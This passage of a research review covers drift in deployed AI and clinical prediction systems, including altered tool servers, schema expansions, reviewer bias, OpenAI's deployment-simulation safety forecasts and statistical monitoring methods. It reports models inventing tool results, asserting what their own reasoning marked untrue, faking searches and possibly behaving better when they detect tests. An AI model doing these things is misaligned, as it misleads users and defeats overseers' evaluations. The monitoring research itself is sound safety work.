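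Replies from seven of the 59 tools (12%) changed, but only one tool's ordinary answers drifted for a reason its users might not expect. A weather tool should give new answers, and the three reinstalled tools changed only the wording of their errors. Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of the seven. However, 18 of the 59 tools returned only errors from the start, so their stable replies provide little information about how they work. The sample also excluded tools that need a password or can make changes, which are the most likely to matter for privacy or authority.

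### Wrong values in successful tasks

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent's results would reveal that a tool had changed. They gave an agent 16 tasks in mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. In one condition, they replaced the servers for these subjects with altered copies that had the same names and definitions but returned some wrong values. They designed the copies to imitate a malicious swap, but a faulty update would look the same to the agent.

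The researchers repeated each call on the original server with the same arguments to find the wrong values. Of the 1,476 calls they could check, 93 had returned a wrong value, and these affected 15 of the 16 tasks. The benchmark still recorded complete success on every task. Its judge, an AI model, rated how well the agent appeared to have completed each task, and an answer based on a wrong conversion can look as complete as one based on the right conversion. The average completion rating was slightly higher with the altered tools (7.89 out of 10) than with the original tools (7.75).

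Checking the tools with saved probes before use cut wrong values from 93 to 20 and affected tasks from 15 to 9. In this run, the check used up to 512 probes per tool and raised no false alarms when the tools were genuine. A simpler check for exact matches with the saved replies, using at most 32 probes, gave similar results and made about a fifteenth as many calls. Exact matching worked because these tools normally return the same answer each time.

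By the same arithmetic as for clean test cases, 32 random probes have an 81% chance of finding a change that affects one request in 20. But adding probes doesn't help if none can reach the change. One of the altered tools calculated a property of a table of numbers that the agent had stored earlier. The probes referred to tables that didn't exist, so the original and the altered copy returned the same error. Probes also can't reveal a change that doesn't affect the reply, such as the tool starting to keep a copy of every request. And if the tool was already faulty when the researchers saved its replies, later replies with the same fault will pass the comparison.

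### Updates that let a tool do more

The simplest definition check compares a tool's description and arguments with the approved versions, and requires new approval if anything differs. It can detect changes of the first two kinds. But it also blocks harmless edits and improvements, and would have blocked GitHub's safer default.

Software developers usually ask only whether an update is compatible, meaning that the new version accepts every call the old one accepted. Compatibility protects programs that already use the tool, but it doesn't limit what the new version may add. For example, version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a user's computer, accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, but a rule written to restrict commands for one shell may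 not restrict them for another.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a check that tests whether every value the new version allows for an argument was also allowed by the old version. The check treats a missing argument as a value of its own, so a new optional argument counts as an expansion. An update that only restricts a tool passes the check, even if some old calls stop working.

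To see how often the two checks disagree, the study compared 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026. Updates changed the arguments of existing tools 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those allowed something new. Most of these additions gave the agent no important new power, but at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Two of the researchers labelled these arguments separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

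An automatic search for suspicious argument names flagged 84 compatible changes. Most of these important expansions came from a few servers, with 62 from only two and none from the official reference servers. Ameur and colleagues therefore present their results as proof that such updates exist, not as an estimate of how common they are across all tools.

They then counted how many times each rule would have asked a user to approve an existing tool again.

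| Rule | New approvals | Changes that pass without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when the description or arguments change | 2,004 | Behaviour alone |
| Ask when the arguments change | 1,197 | Behaviour alone, and new descriptions |
| Ask unless every old call stays valid | 617 | The above, and all compatible changes, including the 412 expansions |
| Ask unless no argument can take a new value (Ameur and colleagues) | 645 | Behaviour alone, new descriptions, and changes that only restrict a tool |

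Every rule would also have required approval for the 907 tools that updates added. The fourth rule requires only 28 more approvals than the third, but it covers different changes, including all 412 expansions. The strictest rule would prompt users about 3.5 times per update, and users who face that many prompts may start approving changes without reading them, though no study here measured how people respond.

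Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products in September 2026, using tests, source code or documentation. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine prompts the user for a new approval when a tool accepts more than before. In the code editor VS Code, for instance, an approval is tied to the tool's identifier and remains valid after the change. Vercel's developer toolkit can report any difference in a tool's definition, but only if the developer turns the check on. The security scanner mcp-scan compared descriptions but not arguments. The documentation for the other two products, Claude Desktop and Cursor, doesn't make clear whether they require a new approval.

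None of the four rules would have protected Mrs Ortiz, because none covers what a tool returns. A daily comparison of the tool's replies with saved ones would have shown at once that every appointment now included the reason for the visit.

### How models cope with renamed fields

Some changes to a tool cause mistakes because the model misuses the new version. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested this in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They changed the tools' definitions but not what the tools do, then gave the model 300 conversations in which it had to write the correct call.

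| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or reordered arguments | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| Outdated or promotional text in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% | 71.0% |

The first drop is two conversations out of 300, which could easily be chance. The model read the new names and used them, but had more trouble choosing between two similar tools. In a tougher test on 200 other questions, with several changes at once and three extra tools, 45 answers went from right to wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on this test.

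A simple program could detect nearly all of these new errors, because the calls lacked a tool name or a required argument. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned the errors to Qwen and let it try again, it corrected 33 of the 45 answers. A renamed field therefore tends to cause a visible failure, while GitHub's changed default produced a valid call with a different effect. The researchers invented the changes they tested, but most of the 11 real changes they looked up at Notion and Stripe were similar.

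Tool changes seem to disrupt longer tasks more. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 123 servers to imitate real updates, then gave agents 201 tasks that each needed about four tool calls. GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse on the rewritten servers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse. The updates added and replaced tools as well as changing arguments, and a mistake in one step can spoil the next. Removing redundant tools or arguments had almost no effect. Both studies measured whether agents completed the task, so a lower score may mean an unfinished task rather than a breach of a safety requirement.

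### From a changed tool to a broken requirement

Kim and Kang's comparisons leave little doubt that the same call can have different effects in different releases of a real tool. How much this raises a system's violation rate depends on three further numbers. Let *a* be the share of requests in which the agent uses the changed tool, *b* the share of those uses in which the change makes a difference, and *c* the share of those in which the difference breaks a requirement. If the affected requests caused no violations before, the change adds *a* × *b* × *c* to the violation rate.

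Suppose 30% of the clinic's requests involve an appointment. The record system now returns the reason for every visit, so *b* is 1. If the assistant passes the reason to someone who has no right to it in 1% of these cases, the change adds 0.3 percentage points, three times the 0.1% bound from January. Now suppose a programming agent creates a repository in one task out of 1,000, leaves out `private` half the time, and the repository needed to be private in half of those cases. Going back to GitHub's older release adds only 0.025 percentage points, although a single published password could still do a lot of damage.

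These inputs are invented because the studies don't supply them. Kim and Kang chose calls that the change would affect, which in effect sets *b* to 1. Ameur and colleagues counted updates whether or not any agent later used the new arguments. An operator could get *a* from its own logs of tool calls, and estimate *b* by sending a sample of those calls to both versions in a test copy of the system. Finding *c* requires knowing who was asking and what they were entitled to receive.

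## Records of deployed systems whose inputs and users changed

An experimenter can swap one tool or add one note and keep everything else the same, but in a working hospital or company, the people, their requests and the way staff record information all change together. Someone then has to work out which change mattered. Hospitals have the longest records of this because they have used prediction models for many years. These models estimate a patient's risk from facts such as age, laboratory results and recent visits. They are much simpler than the clinic's assistant, and their coefficients, the weights on each fact, often stay the same for years while the patients change.

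### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its first version had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases.

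| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who stayed away were probably healthier than those who remained. Their absence would raise the share of patients with an alert, but it can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would be only 14% of 6,634 patients. The additional 410 alerts a day probably came from new patients with COVID-19, many of whom were very ill.

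The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and that many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection. A system can therefore become less useful without making more mistakes. The increase in alerts probably came from a shift in inputs, which a hospital could detect by counting alerts, without waiting to learn who had sepsis.

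Excess alerts also had causes other than the pandemic. In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals train on data from their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) examined this version in 227,091 hospital stays and found that it still produced a heavy burden of alerts, a low share of which were correct.

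### A fixed risk score for American veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives each of its primary-care patients a risk score, called the Care Assessment Needs score, to identify those likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a version that the VA built from 2016 data and began using in January 2019. They applied its original coefficients to patients from each December between 2016 and 2020, about 5.5 million people each time, and checked what happened to them over the next 90 days.

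Several VA programmes flag the 10% of patients with the highest scores. The table shows how well that worked.

| Scores from December | All patients who went into hospital or died | Flagged patients who did so | Share of these outcomes among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

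Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018. But by 2020, flagged patients were less likely to have a bad outcome, and the score wrongly flagged an estimated 18,288 more people than it would have at the 2016 rate.

Almost all of this decline follows from bad outcomes becoming rarer; the score identified high-risk patients as well as before. Because the score always flags 10% of patients, the share of flagged patients with a bad outcome equals the share of bad outcomes it catches, times the overall rate of bad outcomes, divided by 10%. For 2016, that gives 0.48 × 3.8% ÷ 10%, or about 18%. With the same 0.48 and the 2020 rate of 3.0%, it gives about 14%.

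The model's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the rate of bad outcomes fell by about a fifth. The inputs alone would not have revealed the size of this drop. This suggests that the change was largely a conditional shift, in which patients with the same inputs were admitted to hospital less often than before. Nineteen inputs also changed markedly, including office visits, telephone consultations and hospital stays. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, its performance declined just as much.

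The paper links the decline mainly to the pandemic, but the timing of the decline only partly fits that explanation. The largest one-year fall was between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90-day period after December 2019 ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only begun to affect American hospitals.

The change also affected a measure of care that VA offices track, the percentage of flagged patients who receive a palliative-care visit. The percentage barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the patients receiving visits were a different group. Among flagged patients who had a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. The visits weren't necessarily wasted, since a patient may need palliative care without going into hospital that soon, and good care may itself prevent a hospital stay.

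### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Discrimination and calibration are two aspects of a prediction model's accuracy. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

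*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven kinds of model that predicted kidney injury in hospital and death within 30 days of admission. As the VA patient population changed, all seven still distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients as well as before, but their predicted probabilities matched the actual rates of injury and death less closely.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in everyday use at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed their parameters, inputs or alert thresholds. The table includes the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions have the right spread. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, overestimating high risks and underestimating low ones.

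| System predicts | AUROC in validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope in validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

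In the first two systems, the AUROC barely changed in the first six months while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed this, even though staff act when a patient's predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold, and wrong probabilities change which patients are above it. Calibration often worsens before discrimination does, but an operator can't rely on that order. The scan-based system lost the most discrimination of the four, and its early slope of 0.95 was still statistically compatible with 1.

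Kopanitsa also found that the decline in calibration correlated much more strongly with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patient population. For example, if a laboratory result is still pending when the model makes its prediction, the model receives different inputs for the same patient. These correlations don't prove the cause, and outsiders can't check them because the four systems are anonymised. But staff can count missing inputs immediately, whereas confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks.

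### Gaps between groups of patients

Checking whether a model treats groups fairly requires separate results for each group. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) built three models using data on VA patients' operations in 2013, then tested them on each quarter's operations from 2014 to 2023, 1.74 million in all. The models predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. No hospital used the models, so their predictions could not affect the outcomes.

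The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients, creating a gap in accuracy between the two groups. All three models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, and that gap widened.

Some gaps narrowed, but not always because performance improved. The pneumonia model's calibration stayed level for women and got worse for men, which narrowed the gap between them. Under a certificate that limited only the size of the gap, this decline would count as an improvement.

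Davis and colleagues also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever calibration worsened for patients as a whole. In the model of returns to hospital, this brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to near its original size. In the pneumonia model, it left that gap unchanged and reopened the calibration gap, because it helped men more than women. Recalibration also reduced the share of returns to hospital that the first model predicted to below its starting level, whereas that share had grown over the years in the unchanged model.

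The study used a stricter significance threshold than usual but did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, so individual trends may be due to chance. Still, the mixed results mean that an operator who repairs a system's overall performance has to check its performance for each group again.

### A stricter reviewer hides an improvement

A hospital eventually learns whether a patient had sepsis, but most conversations with an AI system have no such outcome, so someone has to judge them. Changing the judge can make an unchanged system appear to perform differently. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) measured this effect in Zara, an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Zara held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week.

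Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one batch every two weeks. They used a checklist of nine subjects, such as the structure of the conversation, delays, and whether sound and picture matched. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into one index and expressed it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the index varies between interviews.

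The plain average of all reviewers' scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over this period, but the reviewers changed. Reviewer A scored alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

Between 9 May and 10 August, for example, the plain average rose by 0.13. By August, B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. Without that effect, the index would have risen by about 0.48.

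Zhang and Esposito corrected the whole series by comparing A's scores with B's within each batch. Both reviewers were judging the same agent in the same fortnight, so the difference between their scores came from the reviewers, not from a change in the agent. With that difference removed and chance variation smoothed out, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations from the end of March to 10 August. A's scores alone, which need no correction for B, showed a similar upward trend. They would be misleading only if A had gradually become more generous.

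A single correction would not work for every score, because Reviewer B was stricter than Reviewer A by 1.40 standard deviations on delays but only 0.13 on conversation structure. They agreed on whether the picture had frozen but not on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B also reported fewer critical failures than A, so a reviewer who is strict about small faults can still be lenient about serious ones.

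The rising index also obscured a temporary increase in critical failures, such as lost data or badly mismatched sound and picture. These rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to 6.3% in May, following a large April release that improved the index by 0.20, then fell to 2.5% in August. A fault in the recording system may explain some of these failures, because a candidate who reconnected could overwrite the first part of the recording. Much of the index's improvement came from a drop in the share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure, from 63% to 23%.

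Even a detailed checklist can miss a problem that nobody expected. When micro1 tested one version before release, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely changed. That version never reached candidates.

Like the corrected scores, support requests suggest that the interviews improved. From May to September, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems. The absolute number of interview complaints didn't fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. People may also have become less likely to complain, so the complaints are evidence only of the direction of the change, not its size. They also can't show that reviewing the interviews caused the improvement, because micro1 reviewed the agent throughout and had no unreviewed copy for comparison.

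None of these scores measured alignment-relevant properties such as confidentiality. But if the clinic has two people check its assistant's answers for leaks, it too should have both of them check some of the same answers in every batch, so that it can correct for differences in how they judge.

### Movement between releases

micro1's change log recorded three releases during the study, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Zhang and Esposito estimated how much the agent's performance moved apart from these.

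1. They assumed that its true level wanders at random from week to week, and let *q* be the variance of one week's movement.
2. They treated each batch as a reading of that level with a known margin of error.
3. They found the value of *q* that best explained the differences between successive batches, after allowing for that error.
4. They repeated the calculation while letting the level jump freely between batches on either side of a release, so that only the other gaps affected *q*.

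The performance index typically moved 0.075 standard deviations a week with the releases included and 0.086 without them, so the releases explained little of the average rate of movement. The index moved in a few steps rather than steadily, with one around the April release, one in late May and one in late July. The largest shift, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. When Zhang and Esposito also let the level jump freely in late May, their estimate of the remaining movement fell to zero.

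The late-May step began just as reviewer B arrived, and it may be slightly too large. The reviewers differed least in the 1 June batch, by 0.53, so adding the usual 0.79 to B's scores probably makes that batch look better than it was. This adjustment could not explain the whole improvement, since A's scores also rose over the period.

The study can't determine what caused the step. There are several candidates:

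- micro1 may have changed settings, infrastructure or prompt text that it kept outside the logged code.
- The vendor may have updated the model behind the same version name.
- The interviews may have changed. Software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. (The share of applicants who came through referrals also fell, from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's, but that change began in June.)
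- The April release may have taken several weeks to have its full effect.

Only the third of these is a change in the agent's users or inputs. The first two would be unlogged changes to the agent itself, like the model updates under an unchanged name that Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. studied. The step is therefore good evidence that a change log can miss an important shift, but weak evidence that the shift happened without a change to the agent.

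### Where the five-week horizon comes from

Zhang and Esposito then asked how long an evaluation stays useful if the company stops reviewing and releases nothing new. Let *P* be the variance that remains in the estimate just after the last batch. If the level keeps wandering, the variance after *h* weeks is *P* + *qh*. The evidence is out of date, on their definition, once the standard deviation of the forecast reaches 0.20, the size of the change around the April release. Setting *P* + *qh* equal to 0.20² gives

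*h* = (0.20² − *P*) / *q*.

Their forecasts imply that *P* is about 0.003, and *q* is 0.086², or about 0.0074. The result is (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, which is five weeks. After that, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as the one in April had happened. (With figures for the cost of reviewing and the cost of failures, *q* also helps to determine how often to test.)

The five-week horizon is very uncertain because fourteen batches give only a rough estimate of *q*. The horizon ranges from one to 21 weeks across the 95% interval for *q*.

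The assumption of steady wandering is a bigger problem, because most of the unexplained movement was a single step. If that step was a one-off, the best estimate of *q* is zero and the evidence would never expire. But the data are also consistent with a *q* high enough for the evidence to expire in less than two weeks. Five weeks is therefore not a general rule, though other operators can apply the same calculation to their own repeated measurements.

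### Forecasting misbehaviour from earlier conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave in use. Their method replays old conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026.

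1. They draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An AI grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results.
4. The share of replies with each kind becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates.

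Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made from conversations with GPT-5.2. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marked as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
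| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two forecasts were very close, even though the rate of invented tool results had tripled. The last was wrong by a factor of 21, predicting a large fall in a behaviour that instead became three times as common.

Across three releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Nine of the 20 rates had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, which favoured that assumption. Among the other 11, the forecast was closer than the assumption in eight.

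Williams and colleagues fixed these forecasts before seeing the results but after GPT-5.4's release, because they had improved the method in between. The sample also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to them.

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use than written tests are. Another copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test's results will be too favourable from the first day, even if nothing changes later.

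### How much the conversations contributed

A forecast can be inaccurate because the conversations changed between the old model and the new one, or because the test set-up differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes with an extra run in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own period of use.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 replaying its own | The conversations |
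| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in use | The set-up |

For the behaviours with the largest errors, the set-up mattered more. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for false searches was a factor of 21, so the set-up accounts for a factor of at least eight (21 divided by 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

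A factor of 2.5 could take a system from its certified limit of 0.1% to 0.25% through a change in conversations alone. It is much smaller than the clinic's invented twentyfold rise, probably in part because ChatGPT has so many users that no single new group can change the mix that much. When the researchers replayed older public conversations, from 2023 and 2024, the average error across three models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

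Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the median behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, but for the behaviours that changed most, it was smaller.

OpenAI also updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during those weeks, so this result doesn't prove that changing users matter more than changing models. Chance may also contribute. The sample for GPT-5 held about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or around 15,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs five times in 100,000 replies would appear less than once in a typical week, and its measured rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed. Williams and colleagues conclude only that forecasts may improve if they start from the most recent conversations.

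The set-up is hardest to copy when a model uses tools, because the tools' outputs depend on files and services that have since changed. In a further experiment, the researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff worked with a coding agent, and had another model simulate the tools. A judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a collection of past tool outputs and read-only access to live services. This raised the judge's error rate to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

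### Separating a change of users from everything else

OpenAI's extra run comes closest to isolating a change of users, because the same model answered two sets of conversations in the same set-up. But one set contained earlier replies by GPT-5.2 and the other contained earlier replies by GPT-5.4, so the way the older model replied accounts for some of the difference. The VA's risk score had fixed coefficients, but its patients, the hospitals' admission practices and the record-keeping all changed at the same time. The interview study can't separate the effect of the candidates from the effect of unlogged changes to the agent.

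The clinical records have the clearest evidence of harm, though most of it is indirect. Nurses at Michigan had too many alerts to handle, and the VA's score wrongly flagged thousands more patients, but none of the clinical studies measured whether patients' health suffered. OpenAI's study counts misbehaviour directly, but not what happened to the users afterwards.

The interview study has the clearest improvement, but engineers were working on the agent throughout, so it provides little evidence about unchanged systems. The hospital model stayed the same and caught more returns to hospital each year, which is better evidence that a fixed system can improve, though on only one measure.

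The clinic runs the model itself, so it could repeat OpenAI's comparison by replaying January's and June's requests through the same assistant and comparing the violation rates. It should first replay some of June's requests to check whether the test copy breaks the requirements about as often as the live assistant did. If it doesn't, the test copy differs from the live system, and the clinic needs to find out how before it attributes the violations to the callers.

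## Tests of methods for detecting a change

Replaying old requests can help the clinic explain a change in its assistant's behaviour, but first the clinic has to notice the change. It can measure the assistant in three ways while it is in use.

- It can rerun probes, a fixed set of test requests, with the current folder, the current tools and a frozen copy of the current memory.
- It can have someone judge a random sample of live interactions.
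- It can watch unlabelled signals, which are measurements that don't require anyone to decide whether an answer was right. Examples are the number of requests of each kind and the spread of a safety filter's scores.

| Source of change | Can probes reveal it? | Can a judged sample? | Can unlabelled signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No, because the requests are fixed | Yes | Yes, if the signal depends on what people ask |
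| Users | No | Yes, if the log shows who was asking | Only if the log shows who was asking, or new users write differently |
| Retrieval corpus | Yes, if a probe retrieves the changed document | Yes | Only if the retrieved text or the answers look different |
| Tools | Yes, if a probe makes the affected call | Yes | Only if the tool's definition or replies look different |
| Memory | Yes, if a probe retrieves the new note | Yes | Only if the retrieved notes or the answers look different |

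A probe about Mrs Ortiz's daughter would have worked well because it would have shown the effect of both the March note and the new tool output. But a probe needs a stored correct answer, which can go out of date. If a probe asks the assistant to send Mr Novak's results to Dr Patel and the stored answer is still "send them", the assistant will pass in May by sending them, when it should fail.

A judged sample can reveal even this kind of conditional shift, as long as the person judging looks up who is treating Mr Novak now. Its weakness is that violations are rare, so a small sample usually contains none. Unlabelled signals are cheap and immediate, but most of them show only that something is different, not that it is worse. (The monitor that checks retrieved notes before each answer is an exception, since Al-Tawaha and colleagues trained it to predict violations.)

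### Two violations in a sample of 200

Suppose someone at the clinic judges 200 random interactions a week and raises an alarm if at least two of them broke a requirement. If the violation rate is *v*, the chance of an alarm in any week is

1 − (1 − *v*)²⁰⁰ − 200*v*(1 − *v*)¹⁹⁹.

At January's violation rate of 0.05%, the chance of an alarm in a given week is 0.47%, or one false alarm in about four years. At June's rate of 0.62%, the chance is about 35%, so the average wait for an alarm is just under three weeks. About one time in nine, the wait is longer than five weeks. If the clinic handles 2,000 requests a week, the assistant will produce about 35 violations during an average wait.

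These figures assume perfect labels. Suppose instead that an AI judge labels the 200 answers, catching 90% of violations and wrongly flagging 1% of acceptable answers. In January it would flag about two answers a week, nearly all of them acceptable.

| Who counts the violations | Alarm at | False alarms at January's rate | Average wait at June's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who makes no mistakes | 2 | Once in four years | 3 weeks |
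| The AI judge | 2 | In 62% of weeks | 1 week |
| The AI judge | 7 | Once in three and a half years | 6 months |
| The AI judge, with a person checking each flagged answer | 2 | Once in five years | Just over 3 weeks |

With the judge alone, an alarm threshold of two is useless because the alarm goes off most weeks whether or not anything has changed. Raising the threshold to seven makes false alarms rare again but delays detection of a real change by months. These problems come almost entirely from answers that the judge wrongly flags. Once a person checks the flagged answers, the 10% of violations that the judge misses make little difference.

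Checking two or three flagged answers a week is so little work that the clinic could have the judge label all 2,000 interactions. The person would then read about 20 to 30 answers a week. With an alarm at five confirmed violations, the clinic would get a false alarm about once in eight years and have a 99% chance of detecting June's rate in the first week. Nobody would see a kind of violation that the judge never flags, so the person should also read some unflagged answers.

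*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates the violation rate by taking the judge's rate on many answers and correcting it with a few answers that a person has also labelled. Suppose the judge flags 1.8% of 2,000 answers. On 200 others, it flags three (1.5%) and a person finds one real violation (0.5%). The judge's rate was one percentage point too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate is 0.8%.

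This method limits the chance of a false alarm without assuming anything about how good the judge is. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitoring without true labels requires such assumptions, which are hard to check. But the correction is very rough when violations are as rare as they are at the clinic. One more violation among the 200 would raise the estimate from 0.8% to 1.3%.

The method also tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a recent change. After a year at January's rate, the assistant's average would take about five weeks at June's rate to rise above 0.1%, even if the clinic measured every violation perfectly.

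Small shifts can escape a judged sample for much longer, as Priye and colleagues found when their monitor usually missed a slight conditional shift.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test has a fixed chance, usually 5%, of finding a change when there is none. Repeating the test every day or after every answer adds another chance of a false alarm each time.

The clinic's weekly rule has the same problem, though it develops more slowly. If the true violation rate is exactly 0.1%, the certified bound, the rule raises an alarm about once every 13 months. Over five years, it will almost certainly raise at least one alarm, even though the assistant's violation rate never exceeded the bound.

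*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common way to monitor an AI judge, which is to compare its recent scores with human scores and rerun a standard z-test after every new score. On simulated streams with no change, this method raised a false alarm 75% of the time for one dataset and 67% for another. On streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms for the first dataset and 10 of 60 for the second came before the change, which makes the test look faster than it is.

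Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. One kind, called an e-process, works like a series of bets. The bettor starts with one dollar and bets that violations are more common than an acceptable rate *v*₀. After the *n*th answer, the bettor has

*W*ₙ = *W*ₙ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*(*x*ₙ − *v*₀)),

where *x*ₙ is 1 if the answer was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the answer. If the true rate is no higher than *v*₀, the bettor cannot expect to make money. A standard theorem, Ville's inequality, then limits the chance that one dollar ever becomes 20 to one in 20. An operator who raises the alarm at *W* = 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks.

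For the clinic, *v*₀ could be the certified bound of 0.1%. With *λ* = 5.2, each violation multiplies the bettor's money by about 6.2 and each clean answer reduces it by about 0.5%. The alarm goes off if there are two violations in roughly the first 125 answers, or three in the first 475.

With bets of a fixed size, a long quiet period uses up the money. One clean week of 200 answers leaves about a third of it, so the bettor would take a long time to recover after several good months. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test avoids this by never letting the running total fall below its starting point, so it stays ready to react. However, it will eventually raise a false alarm, and its operator can choose only how often false alarms happen on average.

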